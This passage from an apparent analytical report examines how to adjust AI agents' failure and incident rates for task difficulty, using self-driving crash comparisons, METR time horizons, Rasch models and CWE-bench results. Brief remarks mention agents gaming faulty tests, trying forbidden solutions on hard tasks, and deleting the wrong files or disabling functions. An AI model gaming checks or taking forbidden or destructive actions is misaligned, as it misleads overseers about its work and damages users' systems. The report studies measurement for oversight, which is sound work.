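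The analogy is weakest at the baseline. A pupil's reading scores in successive years correlate at about 0.8 because they measure much the same skill in the same child. Most agent tasks occur only once, so a bug that an agent fixes today has no score from last year, and the previous bug in the same repository may have been a typo. A repository's history can therefore show that its tasks are harder than average, but not which ones are hard. If a manager sends each repository's hard tasks to agent B and its easy ones to agent A, a repository baseline won't correct for the difference in difficulty.

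Incidents also carry less information than test scores, since each task usually either goes wrong or doesn't. If a user's tasks fail 10% of the time in the long run, the rate over the last 20 tasks will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Pupils also take the same test, but people detect agents' failures much more often in some kinds of work than in others. A repository where nobody checks the results will have a low baseline, and the first agent to work there under a careful reviewer will look much worse than its predecessors.

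## What happened when self-driving cars' crash rates were adjusted?

An analyst can observe much of what makes driving difficult, including the type of road, the part of the city and the time of day. Companies have also published crash rates for automated driving since 2018, so outsiders have had years to adjust the figures and argue about them.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. In its quarterly safety reports, Tesla gave the average miles between crashes with Autopilot on and off, counting a crash when an airbag or other restraint deployed. From July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as cars driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on.

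But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars generally crash less often per mile. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted for this using two outside datasets. In an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. In a national study that recorded 3,500 drivers, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

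Tesla didn't publish separate rates for each type of road, so Goodall assumed that the national ratio of 2.01 also held for Teslas. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its rate on freeways, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f = 22.3

and the rate on other roads is 2.01 × 22.3 = 44.9. Direct standardisation to the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other driving gives

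0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, with safety features | Autopilot lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021, raw | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| First quarter of 2021, adjusted | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Average of 11 quarters, raw | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Average of 11 quarters, adjusted | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |

If the 2.01 ratio is right, road type therefore accounts for most of Autopilot's apparent advantage. At a ratio of 2.33, the advantage would disappear. The ratio depends on which crashes are counted. Goodall used a category that includes crashes with as little as $1,500 of damage, and crashes in that category were more than ten times as frequent as those Tesla reported. In the same national data, crashes in which an airbag deployed were slightly more frequent on freeways than elsewhere (29 against 26 per 100 million miles). With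 that ratio, Autopilot's advantage would be about 47%, slightly more than the raw figure. The airbag rates are weak evidence because they come from only about ten crashes, but they show how much the result depends on the ratio, which Tesla could have supplied.

Tesla owners include few drivers under 25, who crash most, and many aged 55 to 74. Adjusting Tesla's crash rates to match the ages of all American drivers raised them by about 11%. The same increase applies to Autopilot and manual driving, so it makes Teslas look worse against the average car but doesn't change the comparison between the two modes.

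Neither adjustment accounts for drivers' choices about when to use Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, which includes only some of the crashes that happen after drivers switch it off.

The mileage can be wrong too. In 2017, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that Teslas' rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after the company introduced Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. Quality Control Systems obtained the data through a lawsuit, and its report *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that the mileage records did not support the claim.

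### What Tesla publishes now

Tesla's main figures now concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets but still needs a driver to watch it. The company published its most detailed safety data up to that point in November 2025, a few weeks after the co-chief executive of its rival Waymo had called for more openness, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. In February 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported these updated figures:

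| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Tesla, manual, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Tesla, manual, without them | 860,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has 88% fewer major collisions per mile than the average American driver, but only 59% fewer than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The second comparison is fairer because the cars, and probably the owners, are more alike. The FSD figure comes from 830 collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, so chance is not a serious concern. But the overall figures don't show which roads people used FSD on or when they chose to switch it off.

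Critics also question whether Tesla's figures can be trusted. Goodall told The Verge that FSD seems on the surface to be performing fairly well, but put "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions". Senator Markey's office, in a letter to NHTSA, questioned whether Tesla had rigorous data behind its safety claims, including a claim of "85% less crashes" based on a revised method.

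Tesla's strongest reply is its European data, which separate highways from other roads and so remove the main problem with the old Autopilot comparison. EVWire reports that between April 10 and July 26, 2026, FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 collisions, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. The data can't show how FSD would do alone, because every FSD mile had a driver ready to prevent a crash.

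### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes how many miles its driverless robotaxis travel in each city, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo's researchers use these data to compare the robotaxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties, which they calculate from police and mileage records.

The most important adjustment is for place. People crash more often in dense parts of a city, and Waymo's cars spend much of their time there. The researchers therefore divide each city into small areas and calculate

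expected crashes = Σ (Waymo's miles in an area) × (human crash rate in that area)

This is the same method used to calculate a hospital's expected deaths, with human drivers as the reference group. The comparison leaves out freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have since built human benchmarks for freeways, using data from four states.

The other large adjustment is for crashes that people don't report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor crashes. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the true human rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher.

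In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 7.1 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo has continued to update the results, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026:

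| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury figure corresponds to about 183 crashes where 1,024 were expected, an O/E ratio of 0.18. Accounting only for chance variation in Waymo's count gives a range of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes where 58 were expected, so a similar calculation gives a wider range of 85% to 99%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this correction.

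The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. An automated car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

### An independent check

The newest independent study is *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of automated cars' crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car. This replaced the opposite approach of estimating how many crashes human drivers had failed to report.

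This choice reversed the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and events that weren't crashes on public roads. That is 7.4 per million miles, which would have made Waymo seem 83% worse than human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But only 64 of the 372 were serious enough to report to the police, even counting the doubtful cases. Counting only those 64, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

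Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, and the crash descriptions often lacked detail. Across all companies in the federal data, reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they considered not reportable. This suggests that their judgments were reasonable but far from exact.

Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for where within a city Waymo drives. Their overall human rate also weights each city by its human traffic, while Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes and an O/E ratio of 64 / 192 = 0.33, almost the same as their 0.32.

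The choice of benchmark matters much more within individual cities. These are the rates of injury crashes per million miles in the two analyses:

| City | Waymo's analysis: Waymo | Waymo's analysis: humans | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo | Teoh and colleagues: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |

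The two crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ more than fivefold. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice of area is the better match, but it makes the 90% reduction Waymo reports in San Francisco rely heavily on a model of how risk varies between neighbourhoods. The reduction in Teoh and colleagues' data is 76% for injury crashes and 35% for all reportable crashes.

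Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of Waymo's first 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Even compared with people driving the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

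The same kind of comparison can also show that an automated driver crashes more often than humans. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but Cruise, a competitor that has since shut down, crashed significantly more often. Cruise had driven less than a million miles without a driver.

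### Remaining doubts

None of these comparisons fully adjusts for driving conditions. Waymo's cities get little snow, so the results don't cover driving in snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but human mileage records are annual averages and can't be split by hour. Of Waymo's reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo drives more at night, the human benchmark is too low and the comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

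Speed may bias the comparison the other way. Almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads tend to do less harm, but without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from Waymo using those roads more.

Another problem is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. The public benefits from having fewer injuries because cars are empty, but that doesn't mean the software drives better.

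Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate only 1.1 would be expected, with about a one-in-three chance of none. Over 271.3 million miles, about six would be expected, so the data are only now becoming informative. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this problem and have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

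The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo's comparison is suitable for estimating the effect of replacing current traffic with its cars. A city choosing between Waymo and a trained, sober driver would need to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of trained, sober drivers.

### What office and coding agents lack

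Researchers could adjust crash rates because a mile is the same distance for every driver and odometers record it. An AI agent's task, however, can be a one-line correction or a day's work, and one firm may log as a single task what another logs as ten. Even for cars, mileage is often unavailable because no national rule requires companies to publish it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types among reported crashes. This method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show which company crashes more often.

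A crash is also hard to miss. Sensors record the contact, another driver may complain, and federal law requires a report. Agents that do office work or write code have no comparable system for detecting and reporting their ordinary failures, and users never notice many of them.

Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, on roads broadly similar to those Waymo used. Few offices record how often their staff reconcile an account wrongly or introduce a bug, so AI agents will usually have to be compared with other agents, perhaps only a handful. But unlike a drive on public roads, an agent's task can be repeated from the same starting point. An operator can restore the starting files, give the task to several agents or to one agent many times, and count how often it goes wrong.

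## How is difficulty measured once tasks have been attempted?

An analyst who can repeat a task can measure its difficulty by timing skilled people as they do it, or by giving it to many agents and working out the difficulty from which of them succeed. Both methods require people or agents to attempt the task, so predicting the difficulty of a new task is a separate problem.

### Timing people

METR bases its time horizons on how long people take to complete tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, from spotting which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.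 The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

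Agents' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. If the ratio is five, then β = ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1. Each tenfold increase in task length then lowers the log-odds of success by 0.86 × ln 10 = 1.98. An agent with o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes would therefore succeed at 88% of 11-minute tasks and 12% of 18-hour tasks.

Human time has the advantage that it doesn't change when a better model comes out, but it depends heavily on who does the task. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times did. A firm that asks its own engineers how long a job would take will get an estimate closer to a maintainer's time. If that estimate is ten times too short, the curve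 above would predict 88% success when the true rate is 50%.

The measured times have errors too. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the averages leave out the failures. People who find a task hard are more likely to give up, so the averages are probably too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that makes every task look too short by the same factor doesn't affect comparisons between agents, because it rescales all the horizons equally. But comparisons could be affected if METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, since those tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

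### Models that outgrow the tasks

Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). These tasks were becoming too short for models such as Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for that model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could solve nearly all the tasks, that few of them were very long, and that the human times for those long tasks were often guesses.

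Adding tasks helps only if someone can time them. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger collection of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in that collection and used an expert's estimate instead.

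*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, goes further in this direction. It adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

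It is hard to measure how long people take on an open-ended task unless they agree on when it is finished. Long tasks require too much labour, since timing four people on a month-long project takes four months of skilled work. As models improve, METR's measure of difficulty therefore relies less on timing people and more on expert judgement.

### Long office tasks

The link between time and difficulty that METR found in software is much weaker in other work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers with experience of the job rated more than 60,000 answers by 41 language models to 12,078 examples of workplace tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and a tenfold increase in a task's duration lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. That would lower a 60% success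 rate to about 53%, whereas METR's slope of about 1.98 would lower it to 17%.

Several features of the study may flatten the slope. Workers estimated how long tasks take instead of timing them, and random error in those estimates weakens the measured link between duration and success. But to reduce the slope from 1.98 to 0.27, error alone would have to account for roughly 85% of the variation in reported durations, which seems too much. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks for which GPT-4 had predicted a time saving of at least 10%, which removed some of the work that models are worst at. The kind of task may matter too, since a long report may take a person a day just because there is a lot to type, while a failed step in a long programming job can ruin everything after it.

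For an operator, the choice of slope can reverse a verdict. Suppose average agents fail at 40% of half-hour tasks, and an agent that does only five-hour tasks fails at 60 out of 100:

| Slope per tenfold increase in time | Expected failures | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −1.98 (METR's software tasks) | 83 | 0.72 |
| −0.27 (workplace tasks) | 47 | 1.29 |

The same record is much better than average with one slope and much worse with the other. Office work has no single right slope either. When Mertens and colleagues analysed each family of jobs separately, about half had slopes between −0.14 and −0.39, and in the rest they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. The kind of job mattered more than the task's duration. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the text-based parts), a gap almost three times as large as the effect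 of a tenfold increase in duration. OpenAI's figures for its own agents showed the same pattern. An operator who adjusts for human time should therefore estimate the slope from the same kind of work its agents do, and should expect time to explain little in some kinds of work.

### The Rasch model

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who got which questions right. It doesn't require data on how long test-takers took. Exam designers developed it to compare pupils who had answered different questions.

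Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which has one number for each agent and one for each task. Suppose an agent's odds of success are its strength, s, divided by the task's resistance, d. An agent twice as strong then has twice the odds on every task. Writing ability as θ = ln s and difficulty as b = ln d gives

P / (1 − P) = s / d = exp(θ − b)

and solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

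In the Rasch model, an agent succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. METR's curve has almost the same form, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, where t is the time people take to do the task and h is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. The main difference is that METR gets the difficulty from people's times, while in the Rasch model it is estimated from the agents' results.

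Agents A and B fit this model well. These are their log-odds of success, from the failure rates in the first table:

| Tasks | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ln(97/3) = 3.48 | ln(98/2) = 3.89 | 0.42 |
| Hard | ln(80/20) = 1.39 | ln(85/15) = 1.73 | 0.35 |

The model requires B's lead over A to be the same in both rows, and it nearly is. If B's ability is 0.38 higher than A's and hard tasks are 2.12 more difficult than easy ones, the model reproduces all four failure rates to within 0.3 percentage points. Because the model compares the agents on tasks of the same difficulty, it rates B as the better agent even though B did eight times as many hard tasks.

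### Why not use each task's failure rate?

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a task's difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models were, as well as on how many failed. Measuring difficulty by failure rate alone would be simpler, but it ignores the models' capability.

Suppose a strong agent has an ability of 2 and a weak one has an ability of 0. Only the strong agent has attempted task X, and it failed 40% of the time. Only the weak agent has attempted task Y, and it failed 60% of the time.

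| Task | Recorded failure rate | Fitted difficulty | Strong agent's predicted failure rate | Weak agent's predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 1.6 | 40% | 83% |
| Y | 60% | 0.4 | 17% | 60% |

Either agent would fail more often at X than at Y, but Y looks harder because its observed failure rate is higher. This error is likely in practice because a sensible firm gives its hardest work to its best agent, which makes that work look easier than it is.

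The example takes the two abilities as known, but in practice they have to be estimated. If the agents had no tasks in common, even indirectly through other agents, an analyst could add 5 to the strong agent's ability and to the difficulty of all its tasks without changing any predictions. The data couldn't show whether its tasks were hard or the agent was poor. To use IRT, an operator must therefore give different agents some of the same tasks, or at least the same narrow types of task.

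### A fit to eleven agents

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks. Each task was to find and repair a security weakness that the researchers had planted in an open-source program, without knowing what or where it was. The researchers fitted a Rasch model and grouped the agents into three tiers. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top tier, 61% for the middle and 42% for the bottom.

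In these figures, the top tier's log-odds of success are 1.53 higher than the bottom tier's, and in a Rasch model that gap is the same on every task. The top tier should therefore succeed 34% of the time on a hard task where the bottom tier succeeds 10% of the time, and 98% of the time on an easy task where the bottom tier succeeds 90% of the time. The same agents' lead, which is 35 percentage points on the median task, would be 24 points on the hard task and 8 on the easy one.

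Every agent attempted every task equally often, so ranking tasks by fitted difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by failure rate. The fit also places tasks and agents on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks are above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent should fail at them more than half the time. The 95% interval for the number of such tasks is 48 to 78.

### Do the two measures agree?

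They agree well over a wide range of tasks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used a version of IRT with a second number for each task, its discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The higher a task's discrimination, a, the more sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones, and at zero it doesn't separate them at all. On METR's tasks, fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and a task one unit more difficult took people about 2.26 times as long. An analyst can use this relationship to estimate human times for new tasks from agents' results alone.

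METR's tasks take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours, and a straight line relating difficulty to human time can fit that range well overall but badly in one part. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on METR's larger collection. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the curve was close to linear elsewhere. A firm whose tasks all take people 2 to 30 minutes can therefore learn almost nothing from human time about which ones are hard.

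Tasks that take humans the same time also differ a great deal in difficulty. If a model's chance of success depended only on human time, about 60% of its sets of repeated attempts at a task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Many tasks that should have had a middling chance of success, based on human time, were ones a given model could either do reliably or not do at all. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier work at METR that found only a weak link between human time and success when models had to understand videos.

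### Where fitted difficulties go wrong

IRT's scale has no natural zero, because only the difference θ − b affects the predictions. Analysts usually set the average ability in the reference pool to zero, so every difficulty is relative to the agents in the pool. Suppose an average agent fails half the time at tasks of difficulty 0. A year later, the operator has kept that agent but replaced the rest of the pool with agents one unit stronger. The same tasks now have a difficulty of −1, and an average agent fails at them 27% of the time. The agent that was kept still fails half the time, but its O/E ratio has risen from 1.00 to 1.86. English hospitals' mortality ratios likewise rose because other hospitals had improved.

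The usual remedy is to keep some old tasks as anchors and hold their difficulty fixed while fitting the rest. But once every new agent solves the anchors, they no longer show how much better the new agents are. The agents' range of ability matters as well as their date. Sun and colleagues deliberately picked models of very different ability, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, to estimate the difficulty of most of their benchmarks. A firm with three similar agents will estimate the difficulty of very easy and very hard tasks badly, because all three agents succeed at the very easy ones and fail at the very hard ones.

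When no agent ever solves a task, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the model's fit, so the estimate depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of a cybersecurity benchmark. In CWE-bench, 20 of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent, and the fit doesn't indicate which of these the next generation of agents will solve.

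Tasks that no agent fails have the opposite problem, which is more serious for incident rates because incidents are usually rare. If eleven agents attempt a task four times each without an incident, the average incident rate on that task could still be over 6%. Most operators will therefore have to estimate difficulty for types of task instead of individual tasks, which brings back the problem of labels that cover very different work.

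A single scale also assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished within three points of each other on CWE-bench, so the Rasch model predicts that they have almost the same chance of solving any given task. Yet Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this is luck, since each agent had only four attempts at each task. Which agent did better also varied by class of security weakness, but each class had only 17 to 40 tasks, so luck could explain part of that too. Better evidence comes from the scheduling simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, in which using the Llama models' record as a guide to a different model in a different scaffold was worse than using no record.

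If agents have different strengths, an agent's adjusted record will depend on which kinds of task it gets, just as the Dutch hospitals' O/E ratios could depend on their share of urgent patients. IRT models that estimate several abilities for each agent can allow for this, but they need much more data.

Finally, the fitted difficulty includes anything that makes agents fail, even if it is unrelated to the work. A task can look hard because its test rejects correct answers or a server crashes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues accepted a task only if a reference repair passed its checks, so the 20 unsolved tasks are possible, but few firms have a reference solution for their daily work. Even CWE-bench counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider blocks it, for instance through a safety filter, so some of the difficulty may come from the filters.

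This does little harm to comparisons between agents if the fault affects them all equally. The larger risk is that the operator blames the failures on the task's difficulty and never repairs the test. An agent that games a faulty test will also seem to have done something difficult. Liu and colleagues' discrimination number can help find such tasks. If strong agents do no better than weak ones at a task that some agents solve, something other than ability is determining the result, and someone should check the task.

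### Difficulty and harm

All of these measures concern whether an agent finishes its task correctly. But an incident can also be a harm or rule violation along the way, and harder tasks aren't necessarily more likely to lead to harm. Proving a theorem is hard, for example, but is unlikely to hurt anyone. An agent could do more harm by deleting the wrong files while freeing up space on a company's server, even though that task is easy.

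Suppose the average agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks, easy or hard, and A and B have each done so 10 times in their 1,000 tasks. Both are exactly average. Now suppose an analyst assumes that harm is proportional to the chance of failure. Taking the average of A's and B's failure rates (2.5% on easy tasks and 17.5% on hard ones), A's work has 40 expected failures and B's has 145. The analyst divides the 20 expected harmful acts in the same proportion:

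A: expected = 20 × 40/185 = 4.3, O/E = 10 / 4.3 = 2.3

B: expected = 20 × 145/185 = 15.7, O/E = 10 / 15.7 = 0.64

A now looks more than twice as harmful as average, and B looks unusually safe, only because B does harder work.

Harm may well increase with difficulty in some kinds of work. Hard tasks take more steps, which give an agent more chances to break something, and an agent that can't find a legitimate solution may try a forbidden one. But the analyst has to estimate the relationship between difficulty and harm from data on harm. The analyst can fit the Rasch model with "caused an incident" as the outcome instead of "failed", which gives each task a separate difficulty for each type of incident. Harmful acts are rarer than failures, so these estimates will be less certain.

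In CWE-bench, the two outcomes can differ within one task. A repair passes only if it blocks the attack and leaves the program's existing functions working, and the published fit uses this combined result. An agent that closes a security hole in a file server by disabling downloads therefore gets the same failing result as an agent that refuses the task, although only the first has damaged the program.

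## Can the difficulty of a new task be predicted before the agent starts?

Most tasks in a working agent's log came up once and went to one agent, so an operator can't measure their difficulty by timing people or fitting a Rasch model. If an agent fails to fix a bug and an engineer then repairs it by hand, nobody learns how often other agents would have failed. To adjust for the difficulty of such a task, the operator has to predict it from what was known when the task arrived.

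### Predicting from a task's description and code

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this on four coding benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, which costs $350 to $500 to run with a single agent. They hid the results for a fifth of the tasks at a time and predicted them in four steps:

1. Fit a Rasch model to the remaining results, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b.
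2. Describe each task by a list of numbers, f. Some are a language model's ratings on a fixed rubric, such as 1 to 5 for how much specialised knowledge the task needs, or 0 to 3 for how far the description gives away the solution. The rest are an embedding, the long list of numbers by which a language model represents a text.
3. Find the weights w and constant c that best predict difficulty from these numbers, by minimising Σ(b − w·f − c)² + λ‖w‖². The λ term penalises large weights, so that the formula doesn't fit accidents in the data.
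4. For a hidden task, calculate the predicted difficulty b̂ = w·f + c and put it into the Rasch formula with the agent's ability θ to get its chance of success.

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.841. A baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task scored 0.718, and a Rasch model that had seen the hidden results scored 0.945. The predictor therefore closed 54% of the gap between the baseline and the Rasch model.

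But two of its sources of information were the tests that check a repair and the correct repair itself. Benchmarks have these because their makers started from bugs that people had already fixed. When a user reports a new bug, neither exists. Ge and colleagues also measured how well the rubric ratings alone did as they added each source:

| Information about the task | AUC | Share of the gap closed |
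|---|---|---|
| None | 0.718 | 0% |
| Problem description | 0.786 | 30% |
| Plus the state of the code | 0.797 | 35% |
| Plus the tests | 0.833 | 51% |
| Plus the solution | 0.845 | 56% |
| Agents' results on the task | 0.945 | 100% |

The information an operator normally has at the start gets about a third of the way to fully predicting a task's difficulty. Even learning the state of the code took extra work, because a second agent had to explore each repository first, exchanging up to 100 messages.

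A task's description predicts its difficulty better for some kinds of work than for others. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the description alone scored 0.789, and adding all the other information raised this only to 0.799. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, the description alone scored 0.710, no better than the baseline of 0.718. A request to speed up a function apparently gives little indication of how hard that will be.

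Predictions were also weaker on benchmarks left out of training. When trained on the other three benchmarks, the predictor using rubric ratings scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571, ceiling 0.913) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637, ceiling 0.912). These predictors were still given the tests and solutions, so an operator starting on a new kind of work with only the users' requests should expect weaker predictions.

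Simpler methods do worse. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the words of the bug report and the name of the repository. These predictions scored 0.598 and 0.616 on their two largest collections, where predictions based on past failure rates had scored well above 0.9.

### Why AUC flatters a predictor

An AUC of 0.841 sounds close to perfect, but much of it has nothing to do with tasks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why. For a successful attempt by agent a at task t and a failed one by agent a′ at task t′,

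AUC = P(θ_a − b̂_t > θ_a′ − b̂_t′)

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the b̂'s cancel and this becomes P(θ_a > θ_a′), the chance that the successful attempt came from the stronger agent. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and a weak one succeeds at 40 of the same tasks. Together they have 120 successes and 80 failures, which make 9,600 pairs. The predictor correctly ranks the 4,800 pairs in which the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed. It incorrectly ranks the 800 pairs in which the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed. The remaining 4,000 pairs are ties because both attempts came from the same agent.

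AUC = (4,800 + 4,000 × ½) / 9,600 = 0.71

Krsteski and Meyer found almost the same figure in real data. They collected results from 497 combinations of model and scaffold on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. Even randomly shuffling the true difficulties among the tasks scored 0.610.

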